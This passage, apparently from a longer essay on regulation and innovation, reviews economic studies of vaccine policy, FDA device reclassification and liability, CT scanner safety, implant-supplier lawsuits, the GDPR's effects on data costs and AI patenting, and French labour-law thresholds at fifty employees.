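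Finkelstein found little sign that the new trials crowded out others. Trials for the unaffected diseases kept rising, and she argues that large drug companies can usually find the money for another trial. But the policies had no detectable effect on patents or animal studies, even after ten years. In the first three years, almost all the new trials came from companies that already sold vaccines and probably already had candidates to test. The policies changed which existing ideas companies took forward, but there is little evidence that they changed early-stage research.

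The additional research was not always useful. The flu vaccines of the early 1990s were about 58 percent effective, and experts thought 85 percent was achievable, so a better one could save many lives. In 2003 the FDA approved a nasal spray, the first new flu vaccine since 1978, which Finkelstein links to the Medicare policy. She valued its benefits at $4.3 billion a year, assuming the FDA would later approve it for older people, but two decades later the FDA had still approved it only for people under 50. Finkelstein counts the additional research on hepatitis B, about $20 million a year, as a waste, because existing vaccines were already about 95 percent effective and companies were mainly competing for a share of a market the government had just enlarged.

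## Medical devices when approval rules are lifted or a safety scandal breaks

The 1962 drug law applied to every American drug company at once, so economists had no good comparison group. Medical devices offer better comparisons. The FDA sorts devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers, into three classes by risk, and it sometimes moves one type to a less strictly regulated class while leaving similar types where they are. Lawsuits and accidents have also affected only some types of device. Economists have used these events to study what firms invent when approval gets easier or when unsafe products become more costly to sell.

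### Three classes and a defence in court

The table describes the classes, with cost figures that Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, takes from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

| Class | Risk | What a firm must do before selling | Average cost of dealing with the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Usually just register with the FDA | |
| II | Moderate | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24 million |
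| III | High | Obtain premarket approval, generally with clinical trials | $75 million |

The classes also differ in how easily an injured patient can sue. American states make companies liable for defective products, but a company whose device has passed federal review can sometimes argue that federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted this argument for Class III devices with premarket approval. According to Rogers, many Class II devices also had substantial protection in the 1990s. Class I devices had none, because the FDA had not reviewed them.

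When the FDA moved a device from Class II to Class I, its makers no longer had to go through a review, but they lost a defence in court. Moving a device from Class III to Class II made approval easier and left most of that defence in place.

Rogers uses a simple model to explain why losing the defence could increase safety research. A firm in Class II has to reach a set level of safety and gains nothing by going further, like the power plant with the 90 percent scrubber. A firm in Class I keeps spending on safety until another dollar saves less than a dollar in expected damages. If the required level was low, removing the requirement can lead the firm to do more.

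### Moving devices out of the strictest class

Rogers collected the FDA's reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and matched them to company submissions, accident reports and about 1.2 million patents. The results for moves from Class III to Class II rest on 12 device types, including soft contact lenses and digital mammography machines. Rogers left out the types that the FDA moved at a company's request. Patents for those types rose more than twice as much, probably because companies ask when they already have something to sell.

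Because the moves happened in different years, Rogers used a stacked difference-in-differences design, which avoids comparing late movers with early ones. It builds a small dataset for each reclassified type and its comparison types, then estimates all the datasets together. Rogers used three sets of comparison types: those with similar earlier patenting that never moved, those that treat similar conditions, and those that moved only after the data end. For example, the FDA moved soft lenses for daily wear but kept lenses for extended wear in Class III.

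| Yearly figures per type of device | Before the move | Increase, against similar types that never moved | Increase, against types for similar conditions | Increase, against later movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | 11.6 (141%) | 24.9 (302%) | 23.5 (284%) |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | 3.0 (316%) | 3.2 (337%) | 3.1 (321%) |

Rogers prefers the comparison with similar device types that never moved, which gives the headline figures of 140 percent for patents and 315 percent for submissions. Later patents also cited the new patents two to three times as often as the old ones.

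Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually. Some early submissions were probably for products that firms had already developed but not thought worth the cost of approval, including devices already on sale in Europe. When Rogers kept only patents that a language model classified as describing a regulated device, the absolute increase in patents shrank by about a third, so part of the increase was in related technology such as drugs.

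Submissions rose by about 850 percent among the quarter of firms with the least FDA experience and by about 50 percent among the most experienced. This suggests that part of the burden of approval is learning how to get through the process.

Ariel Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) supports this idea for high-risk devices. The first firm to bring out a new kind of device spent about 34 percent longer (roughly seven months) in approval than the firms that followed. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, but approval became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it required. A regulator can therefore speed up approval without lowering the standard.

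Rogers also checked whether research moved away from closely related devices and found no statistically significant change, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out such a shift. The best estimate is a fall of 2.4 patents a year in each related type, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of more than 5 to a small rise.

There is little sign that the additional research improved safety. Patents that mentioned safety became more common by Rogers's main measure, but not by other measures. Serious accidents did not change consistently, although reports of hospitalisation rose in the preferred comparison. In a rough calculation, Rogers compares about one additional death a year per type of device, valued at $10.8 million, with $32 million in benefits from new inventions. The margin of error for deaths includes zero, and part of any rise could come from more people using the devices.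 For these 12 types, lighter approval clearly raised the rate of innovation but did little to shift it towards safety.

### Devices that lost their legal protection

The FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I mostly in two waves, in 1996 and 1998. These were simpler products, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, and the FDA chose them largely by their past accident records. Patents rose by about 62 percent, but this estimate is not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. The number of new firms filing patents rose by a statistically significant 72 percent. Prices of the procedures that use these devices fell by about 27 percent (Rogers reports this as 32 log points).

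To measure safety research, Rogers searched the titles and abstracts of patents for words such as "safety", "hazard" and "injury". Only about 2 percent of patents contained one, so Rogers recorded whether each type of device had at least one such patent in a given year. Before the move to Class I, a device type had one in 4.6 percent of years. The move raised that share by 4 percentage points, roughly doubling it.

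This measure can rise without any change in the direction of innovation, because the more patents firms file, the likelier it is that at least one mentions safety. If each patent had kept the same small chance of mentioning safety, a 62 percent increase in patents would have raised the figure from 4.6 to about 7.3 percent, which is two thirds of the actual increase. Rogers's other ways of finding safety patents also show increases, but these range from about 40 percent to a quadrupling.

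Accident reports suggest that the reclassified devices became safer. Reports of hospitalisation were 61 to 71 percent lower than Rogers would have expected without the change, and deaths were probably lower too. Reports rose for devices in general because the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, though they rose much less for the types that had moved to Class I. Rogers acknowledges that this expansion inflates the early estimates, but reports from hospitals and other sources, which it did not affect, show the same pattern, and so do product recalls. From about seven years after the change, the reclassified types had roughly half as many recalls as the comparison types.

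### Firms too small to pay damages

Rogers attributes the improvement to liability, which should affect large and small firms differently. Suppose a defect has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 million in damages, and a $500,000 redesign would cut the chance to 1 percent. For a firm with $300 million in assets, the redesign saves $1 million in expected damages, so it is worth doing. A firm with $10 million in assets is what economists call judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. It can lose at most $10 million, so the redesign saves it only $100,000 in expected damages and is not worth doing.

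After the moves to Class I, the chance of filing a safety patent rose by more than 150 percent among the largest third of firms, and by less among smaller ones. Serious accidents also fell less for the smaller firms. The smallest firms had the largest increase in patents overall, which suggests that safety patents did not rise only because firms filed more of everything. The test covers only publicly listed companies, so it leaves out the start-ups most likely to be judgment-proof.

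Rogers's other test uses a 2015 decision that moved more than 200 types of device from Class II to Class I. By then most Class II devices had little protection from lawsuits, so the move made approval easier without changing the legal risk. New firms entered quickly, and the number filing patents nearly doubled within two years, but neither serious accidents nor recalls changed significantly. If competition or innovation in general had made the earlier devices safer, it should have made these safer too. The test compares accidents and recalls, so it is only indirect evidence about research.

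The timing of changes in legal protection is also a problem for Rogers's explanation. Class II devices lost much of their protection in 1996, when the Supreme Court decided *Medtronic v. Lohr*. The first wave of moves to Class I came that same year, and the second came in 1998. Devices that stayed in Class II had therefore also become easier to sue over, so moving to Class I changed a firm's legal position less than the explanation requires, especially in 1998. The difference between large and small firms is still hard to explain without liability, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

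If liability does prompt safety research, it will prompt the least in small firms, which also responded most to easier approval. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay the damages and could charge more for risky products or insist on precautions.

### How long people have used a device

Firms can only work on dangers they know about, so Rogers tested whether the effect of reclassification depended on a device type's age, counted from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission. For each type, Rogers estimated how reclassification changed the share of accident reports that were serious, and compared that change with the type's age.

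Moving a device type to a lower class had better estimated effects on safety when the type was older. The estimated effect changed from harmful to beneficial at an age of about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. Rogers notes that over 80 percent of Class III types are already more than 30 years old and a quarter of Class II types are more than 63, and suggests that many could safely move down.

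These ages are rough. The 30-year figure comes from 25 types of device and the 63-year figure from 293, but in the larger group the link between age and safety is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Rogers also used a language model to find many of the introduction dates, and its answers matched hand-checked dates only moderately well (a correlation of 0.76).

Rogers warns that the findings apply to devices the FDA had judged safe enough to regulate less strictly. They cover improvements to established products, so they give little evidence of what would happen if a regulator stopped reviewing a new and poorly understood technology. The results on age suggest that stopping review in that case would be riskier.

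### The CT scanner accidents

A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles and combines them into detailed images of the inside of the body. Sharper images generally need more radiation, which slightly raises the risk of cancer. In October 2009, the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans because staff had set a scanner incorrectly. The *New York Times* and other newspapers reported this and similar cases for two years, and patients sued the hospital and GE Healthcare, the scanner's manufacturer.

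*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies how firms responded, using American patents on radiation imaging from before and after 2010. It compares eight narrow patent categories that cover safety, such as shielding and dose control, with the other 132. Patenting in the two groups had moved roughly in parallel until 2010. Afterwards, each safety category gained about 1.8 more patents a year than the other categories, an increase of about 110 percent. The gap opened slowly and became statistically significant only in 2013.

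Safety also became more common as a secondary purpose. The share of patents on other features of radiation devices that also listed a safety category rose from about 9 percent in 2005–2009 to 19 percent in 2010–2015.

Submissions to the FDA for devices that emit X-rays or similar radiation also rose by about 30 percent relative to other Class II devices. The increase came mainly from submissions that mentioned the radiation dose.

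To check for crowding out, Galasso and Luo compared the safety patents with patents on medical implants, which firms had little reason to change because of CT scanners. They conclude that research moving out of other radiation technology could account for at most 31 percent of their estimate. This limits how far the estimate is inflated, but it does not show that most of the safety research added to total research. The eight safety categories together gained about 14 patents a year. If each had replaced a patent in the other 132 categories, the average category would have lost about 0.1 patents a year out of roughly 3, a drop too small for the study to detect. Research clearly shifted toward safety, but we cannot tell from the study how much total research grew.

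### Warnings, and a different way to make the image

Some of the new safety features were simple, such as displays that show the dose before a scan begins and alerts that go off when the settings exceed a limit. Manufacturers could have added them earlier, but alerts interrupt a hospital's work, since a supervisor may have to enter a reason and a passcode to continue. Whoever sets the limit may also take on some legal responsibility if a patient is harmed.

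Other research changed how scanners turn X-rays into images. For 30 years they had used a fast method called filtered back projection, which needs a high dose to produce a clear image. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, which allows doses up to 80 or 90 percent lower. Engineers had known of it since the 1970s, but on the computers of the time it took about 45 minutes to produce an image of a single slice of the body, compared with 30 seconds for filtered back projection.

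Faster computers made iterative reconstruction practical, but in 2014 it still produced at most about half an image a second, while filtered back projection produced at least three. Radiologists also had to get used to images that looked unnaturally smooth. Even so, 52 percent of the CT systems submitted to the FDA after 2010 offered iterative reconstruction, and firms released three generations of the software within a few years. As with the vaccines that Finkelstein studied, firms responded partly by adopting an existing idea.

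The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* adds that large and small firms increased their patents by similar amounts, but large firms did more to bring out new products and adopt iterative reconstruction.

The FDA helped bring about the alerts. It investigated the accidents, held a public hearing and found that the manufacturers had broken no rules, but it recommended better safeguards. An industry association published a standard for automatic dose checks in October 2010 and a stricter one in 2013, which followed the FDA's suggestions. The FDA had not asked for iterative reconstruction, so Galasso and Luo attribute that technology mainly to buyers.

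Buyers' behavior supports this account. In a 2002 survey at an American hospital, only 9 percent of emergency doctors thought CT scans raised the risk of cancer. By 2012, nearly all the Canadian emergency doctors in one survey knew that scanning a child's head could cause cancer. American doctors ordered about 20 percent fewer high-radiation scans for Medicare patients than trends in other imaging would predict. Yet hospitals became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. One would expect fewer scans and more purchases if hospitals wanted safer machines.

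The manufacturers also faced lawsuits and possible new regulation, and the study cannot separate their effects from that of demand. Hospitals are expert buyers who can compare doses and may be sued themselves, so firms selling to ordinary consumers might not feel the same pressure.

### When the lawsuits reach a supplier

Lawsuits can also stop useful research when they target a firm that had little to do with the danger. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case that began with an artificial jaw joint the FDA cleared in 1983. Surgeons liked it until many of the joints began to break up inside patients. The manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990.

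Since Vitek could no longer pay, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Patients with silicone breast implants brought similar cases against other suppliers.

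DuPont then stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and so did other large suppliers. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo explain this with a model in which a supplier sells the same material to a small, risky market and a large, safe one. If the expected cost of lawsuits is moderate, the supplier raises its price in the risky market. If that cost exceeds what any buyer there would pay, the supplier stops selling to that market.

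Galasso and Luo found that patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other medical devices after 1990. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so a drop in demand from patients is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patents on the plastics used in implants did not fall, because the suppliers still had other customers. So the firms that patented less were the implant makers, most of whom had nothing to do with the failed products.

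In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from such lawsuits if they did not help design or make the implant. Implant patents recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the harm that some of those devices might have caused. They expect the same problem in artificial intelligence and robotics, where small firms may depend on large suppliers and go bankrupt before they can pay damages.

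### What firms do while a lawsuit lasts

Most lawsuits over devices are against the manufacturer. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 through mass lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average. During a lawsuit, a firm became about 40 percent less likely to submit a new product in the affected category. Other firms in the category also submitted fewer new products, with a drop about half as large. Neither group submitted fewer products in other categories, and submissions in the affected category recovered about two years after the lawsuit ended.

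The drop came quickly and lasted until the lawsuit ended, however long that took, so the time needed to develop a safer product does not fully explain it. Firms may avoid new designs because a patient's lawyer could use one as evidence that the old design was defective.

Meanwhile, patenting in the affected areas did not fall and may have risen, and a larger share of the patents dealt with safety. Galasso and Luo identify those patents by words such as "safe", "failure" and "problem", which firms may choose with the lawsuit in mind. Accident records also suggest a shift toward safety, because a smaller share of the reports on devices introduced during or after a lawsuit involved death or injury.

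Even the threat of being sued can affect research. In 1993 Viscusi and Moore found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo found that when states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, medical device patents fell, presumably because doctors had less need for safer equipment.

The share of safety patents fell back to its earlier level once the lawsuits ended, but the devices that firms introduced afterwards had even fewer reports of death and injury than those introduced during the lawsuits.

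## European data protection law and the kind of AI that firms invent

The rules in the earlier cases applied to what a product or a power plant does, whereas the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, an input that firms use. Firms train many AI systems on personal data, so economists have used the GDPR to study whether a rule can change the kind of AI that firms invent. The GDPR probably did change it, but only slightly. It is much less clear whether the new kind of AI protects people's privacy any better.

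### What the GDPR asks of firms

The GDPR became law in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, including names, email addresses and IP addresses. Firms outside the EU must also comply if they offer goods or services to people there.

A firm needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, for everything it does with personal data. It must state its purpose in advance, keep to it, and use as little personal data as it can. People can ask a firm to correct or delete what it holds about them. The firm must also secure the data, assess risks, report breaches and keep records that prove it has done all this. Regulators can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

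European law had contained most of these duties since 1995, but with much smaller fines. The GDPR bans almost no use of data outright, but it makes data more expensive because firms have to pay for software and staff to keep track of it. It also makes some uses impractical when people refuse consent or a firm cannot reach them. A company that collected addresses to deliver parcels, for example, may need a new legal basis before it can use them to train a model.

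The GDPR also sets principles rather than measurable limits. A European carmaker knew it had to reach 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, but a firm can't be sure how much personal data counts as the minimum. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 research review by Martin and von Grafenstein, cites an industry survey in which nearly 80 percent of German companies had still not fully complied six years after the GDPR took effect.

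### How much costlier data became

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that operated only in the EU with similar American firms, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company, which rents storage and computing power to other firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing about 26 percent less data and using about 15 percent less computing power, relative to the American firms.

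To express these changes as a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between data and computing. It was only 0.32 to 0.44, which means firms cannot easily replace one with the other. At an elasticity of 0.4, a 10 percent rise in the cost of data lowers the ratio of data to computing by only about 4 percent. The ratio fell by more than changes in cloud prices could explain, so they inferred that the GDPR had added a hidden cost to data, which they estimated at 20 percent in the 2024 version of the paper and 22 percent in the 2026 revision.

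| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Total costs rose little because firms spend much more on computing than on data, and even more on staff and equipment. Across all EU firms in these industries, the increase still comes to €18.1 billion a year. Larger firms faced a smaller rise in the cost of data.

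In Acemoglu's theory, a rise in the cost of data should steer research toward using less of it. But a rise of about a fifth is moderate and unlikely to transform the field.

Martin and von Grafenstein reject the estimate. The method depends on the GDPR making storage more expensive relative to computing, and they see no reason why it should, because the law covers every use of personal data, including computation. They also think that firms give up on data mostly because they fear breaking the law, which a modest price increase describes badly. Cloud use fell most among manufacturers, who probably handle less personal data than software firms do. American investment in AI also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, so American firms might have pulled ahead in cloud use even without the GDPR.

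The AI boom could well explain much of the gap in total cloud use between European and American firms, but it explains less well why European firms fell further behind in storage than in computing, since training AI systems takes a great deal of computing. The GDPR very probably made data more expensive, but the 20 percent figure is uncertain. European firms' demand for cloud services still quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American demand grew faster.

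### AI patents that need less data

Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, studied AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021, and sorted them by how much data each technique needs. They counted deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, as data-intensive. The data-saving group has four main kinds of technique:

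- Rules-based systems follow instructions that people have written.
- Bayesian methods combine data with prior assumptions.
- Transfer learning adapts a model trained for one task to another task, using few new examples.
- Synthetic data consists of artificial examples generated by a computer.

Frey and colleagues then compared applicants more and less exposed to EU markets, before and after the GDPR. The more exposed applicants filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. They put the change at about 1 percent in each direction, in a passage quoted by the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*. Most of it came from applicants based in the EU, whose data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and whose data-intensive patents fell by 1.5. Total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1 percent.

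Suppose EU firms had been filing 1,000 AI patents a year, 300 data-saving and 700 data-intensive. If the percentage points refer to shares of the total, the new numbers are roughly these.

| | Data-saving | Data-intensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the GDPR | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| With the GDPR | 312 | 677 | 989 |

The firms gain about 12 patents of one kind and lose about 23 of the other. Carbon dioxide standards for cars did not reduce dirty patents in this way, probably because research on petrol engines remained profitable, whereas the GDPR directly raised the cost of research that depends on personal data.

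The GDPR's push toward data-saving methods among European firms was also small compared with the worldwide shift toward data-intensive methods during the 2010s. American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving patents. The patent data end in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared and companies began competing to train systems on as much text as they could collect.

A bachelor's thesis at Lund University, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), compared AI patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those from Canada and Israel over the same years. It found no statistically significant change in the number of patents or in the share of data-saving ones. This does not contradict Frey and colleagues, because a comparison of five countries could easily miss a shift of one or two percentage points. Canadian and Israeli firms that sell to Europeans also have to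 follow the GDPR, which would make any effect look smaller.

Frey and colleagues also found that established firms gained a stronger position in the market. One likely reason is that a company with many customers can ask them for consent to use their data, while a new one has to get data from others. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study which found that, after California's privacy law restricted trade in data, companies offering voice-controlled AI did better if they already had a lot of their own data.

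### Using less data and protecting privacy

Saving data is different from protecting privacy. A deep learning system that inspects welds may train on millions of photographs with no people in them, while a few simple rules applied to a shopping list can reveal that a customer is pregnant. Transfer learning needs few new examples only because the model has already been trained on many others, which may have included personal data. The number of data-saving patents is therefore only a rough measure of how much research went into privacy.

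The GDPR's duty to minimise data may not require firms to process as little data as possible, though people often read it that way. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, argues that the duty concerns how closely the data is tied to particular people. On that reading, a firm could comply with a very large dataset as long as it had removed whatever identifies the people in it.

When a rule restricts an input, a firm can avoid the input or solve the problem that led to the restriction. Avoidance works well if the harm rises and falls with the amount used. Power plants that switched to low-sulphur coal, for example, polluted less. The harm from personal data depends much more on what a firm does with the data than on how much it uses. An insurer that uses a handful of records to turn away sick people may do more harm than a transport agency that uses millions to plan bus routes.

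Avoiding personal data can even make problems such as discrimination harder to solve. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its AI system unfairly rejects loan applicants from some ethnic groups. It needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, but the GDPR treats that information as especially sensitive, so a cautious bank may prefer not to collect it. The bank then holds less sensitive data but can't check for discrimination. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would let firms use such data to detect and correct bias in any AI system, not only in those the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank partly supported by technology companies, welcomes this change because bias also occurs in systems that aren't classed as high-risk.

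Techniques designed to protect data raise a similar difficulty. Federated learning trains a model on many devices without gathering the raw data in one place, and homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues that data protection law encourages firms to use such techniques, but that the techniques can also improve surveillance. For example, a network of cameras could learn to recognise people without any video leaving the cameras. There would be no central store of video to steal, but the cameras would become better at tracking people.

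Avoidance still has some value, since nobody can steal or misuse data that a firm never collected. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, show that data-driven systems could use much less data than they do now. Where that is true, firms could improve privacy without inventing much. Biega and Finck also describe legal and technical obstacles that make the duty to minimise data hard to carry out.

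### Patents on privacy technology

Patents on privacy technology are a more direct measure of whether the GDPR moved research toward its goal. Martin and von Grafenstein report that Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* found that the GDPR increased research and patenting on technology for complying with it, while the total number of patents did not change. This looks like an AI company moving existing researchers to safety work without hiring more researchers.

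Much of this technology helps firms comply with the law rather than reducing what they learn about people. Martin and von Grafenstein divide it into two groups. Data-governance tools record consent, track where data goes and answer requests from the people it describes. Privacy-preserving analytics, such as homomorphic encryption, let firms analyse data without exposing it. The GDPR created a large market for governance tools, and several start-ups in that market reached valuations above a billion dollars. Firms mostly bought what they needed to comply, and privacy-preserving analytics, which come closer to solving the underlying problem, have struggled to find buyers, apart from synthetic data.

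American companies came to dominate the market for governance tools, even though the law was European. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research that attributes this to strong demand in North America, where firms also had to comply, and to Europe's fragmented markets and weaker technology and investment sectors.

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reach a different result using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. After the GDPR, the EU's privacy patents fell relative to those of other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. This may be because compliance costs lead firms to drop minor inventions and concentrate on valuable ones. Tomić and Dragičević also note that the GDPR, unlike the EU's climate policies, came without public money for the technology it called for. They found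 no absolute fall in EU innovation after the GDPR and estimate that strict regulation explains only about 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States.

Both results can be right. Frey and Presidente compared firms by how much they depended on European markets, so an American company selling in Europe counted as affected. Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with countries that include the United States, where many of those companies are based. If the GDPR prompted an American company to patent a privacy tool, their comparison would count that patent against the EU. Comparing countries is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of a rule that also applies to foreign firms.

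Timing is another difficulty, as it was with the car standards. Tomić and Dragičević found that patenting changed in response to signals of EU policy in the years before the EU adopted a rule, so studies that look for a change in 2018 may miss part of the GDPR's effect.

### More improved products, fewer new ones

Patents cover only part of innovation, particularly in software and services. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, used a regular survey in which German firms report how much of their sales comes from new products. Managers also reported whether data protection rules had affected their firm's innovation, for better or worse. Blind and colleagues compared firms that reported an effect with similar firms that did not, before and after 2018.

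One study found no significant change in total innovation up to 2020, but the mix of new products changed. The share of sales from products that were new to the firm but already on the market rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the share from products new to the market fell by 0.9 points. Most of the change came from small and young firms and from firms in services and knowledge-intensive industries.

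Blind and colleagues suggest that the GDPR forced firms to reorganise their data, which showed them how to improve existing products but left fewer resources for entirely new ones. The idea that compliance showed firms how to improve resembles Porter's argument about environmental rules. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms altered existing products to comply and then reported the altered versions as innovations. Even firms that said the GDPR had hampered them sold 1.6 percentage points more of these improved products, so they apparently did not value the improvements much.

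The comparison also depends on managers' accounts. A manager whose ambitious product had just failed might be quicker to blame data protection, which would make the GDPR look worse for new products than it was. Surveys by Bitkom, a German industry association, have the same problem. In 2019, 14 percent of its respondents said the GDPR had stopped an innovation project in the past year, and since 2020 the figure has been between 56 and 100 percent. The jump suggests a growing burden, but the figures don't measure how valuable the abandoned projects were.

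A more often cited study of Google's app store, by Janssen and co-authors, found that about a third of apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that the GDPR was responsible. Google was purging low-quality apps and changing its review process at the time, and Apple's store did not lose apps on a similar scale. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Google store's app revenue, and a developer with few European users could have left the European market instead of removing its app altogether.

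Another study in the review found that the GDPR made little difference to the number of trackers (code that reports on users, often to other companies) in apps. The evidence therefore does not show that the apps that disappeared were the most intrusive ones, or that the surviving apps were any better for privacy.

Websites responded more at first. Just before the GDPR took effect, European news sites placed about 87 third-party cookies on a typical visitor's computer. These small files let other companies follow a visitor between sites. The number fell to about 32 and then recovered to about 58. Firms kept much of their tracking by asking for consent through pop-up notices. They commonly designed these notices to make agreeing easier than refusing, and regulators mostly tolerated this. Some of this was circumventive innovation, in Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah's terms.

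### Research on medicines

The GDPR also affected research that had little to do with public worries about online tracking. Drug companies need detailed patient data, and the GDPR treats health data as especially sensitive. Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, followed the pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms among the world's largest research spenders from 2013 to 2023, using the different dates at which the EU, Japan and South Korea introduced strict privacy rules. Four years after the rules took effect, affected firms were spending about 39 percent less on research. The fall was larger for smaller firms and for those without foreign affiliates, which could not easily move research abroad. Research spending did not fall comparably in industries that use little data.

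The size of the estimate is hard to reconcile with Koski's own background figures. Drug research spending rose by 68 percent in Europe between 2010 and 2022, against 85 percent in the United States. If Europe had kept pace, its spending in 2022 would have been about 10 percent higher. Both the estimate and these figures could be right if the average firm cut back sharply while a few giants, which dominate the total, kept growing. But the fourth year after the GDPR took effect was 2022, so the estimate also covers the pandemic, which affected some drug companies far more than others. A real effect of some size is still plausible, because Koski finds a larger effect where firms had fewer ways to adapt.

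Mohades and Savona (2025), in *Uncertainty and Investments in Data and R&D*, studied Italian firms from 2002 to 2024 and found that investing in data led them to invest more in research. They argue that data makes the market less uncertain, which makes research projects less risky. If they are right, a rule that makes data more expensive will also reduce some research that is not about data.

Clinical trials declined in a similar way. Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao compared drug companies by how much of their research had been in Europe before the GDPR. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the most exposed companies ran about 18 percent fewer Phase II trials after the law took effect, and trials under the GDPR covered fewer diseases. The law seems to have narrowed drug research as well as slowing it, although nobody intended either effect.

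It is unclear how much of this comes from the GDPR itself, because each country applies it differently and adds its own laws. A study in Finland found that research using medical registries did not suffer after the GDPR, but did after a 2020 Finnish law on reusing health data. Researchers at a German university hospital who wanted to share patient data ended up sharing very little. They blamed the local interpretation of the rules and noted that Dutch and Austrian authorities seemed more accommodating.

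## French labour law and firms close to fifty employees

French labour law has no technological aim. It gives employees a voice in management and a share of the profits, and many of its duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023) used that threshold to study patents. They found that firms just below it innovate less, and that they mostly give up small improvements rather than breakthroughs.

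### The fiftieth employee

Between 1994 and 2007, the period the article covers, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a committee of staff representatives that met at least every two months. The council's budget had to be at least 0.3 percent of payroll. The firm also needed a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing scheme and, if workers asked for one, a union representative. To dismiss nine or more people at once, it needed the labour ministry's approval. The article's online appendix lists about ten such duties.

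The costs recur every year and grow with the firm, so the economists treat them as a tax on profits that begins at 50 employees, at an estimated rate of 2.6 percent. The rate is low, but it applies to the firm's whole profit as soon as the firm reaches the threshold. For example, if each employee brings in €10,000 of profit a year and the duties cost 2.5 percent of profit, a firm that grows from 48 to 50 employees gains €20,000 but pays €12,500, more than 60 percent of the gain. A firm that grows from 80 to 82 also gains €20,000 but pays only €500 more. The rule therefore works like a tax on growth that is heaviest for firms about to cross the threshold.

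The model in the article turns this into a prediction about research. A firm sells a number of products, each made by three or four people, and a successful innovation adds one product. The firm's rate of innovation per product is proportional to

(share of the reward that the firm keeps)^(1/(η−1))

η measures how fast research costs rise as the firm tries to innovate more. The economists set it at 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. A small firm far below the threshold keeps the whole reward from a new product. A firm with 13 products will pass 50 employees if it adds another, and will then owe 2.6 percent of the profit on all 14, or 36 percent of what the new product earns. It keeps 64 percent, and 0.64² is 0.41, so it innovates about 59 percent less than the small firm. A firm already above the threshold keeps 97.4 percent of the reward and innovates about 5 percent less.

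### Fewer inventions at 45 to 49 employees

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 French firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. Only 4,084 of these firms filed a patent during the period studied. The share of firms that patent rises almost linearly with firm size, drops just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly. The economists did not find this slower rise in similar data from Britain and the United States, where duties do not jump at 50 employees.

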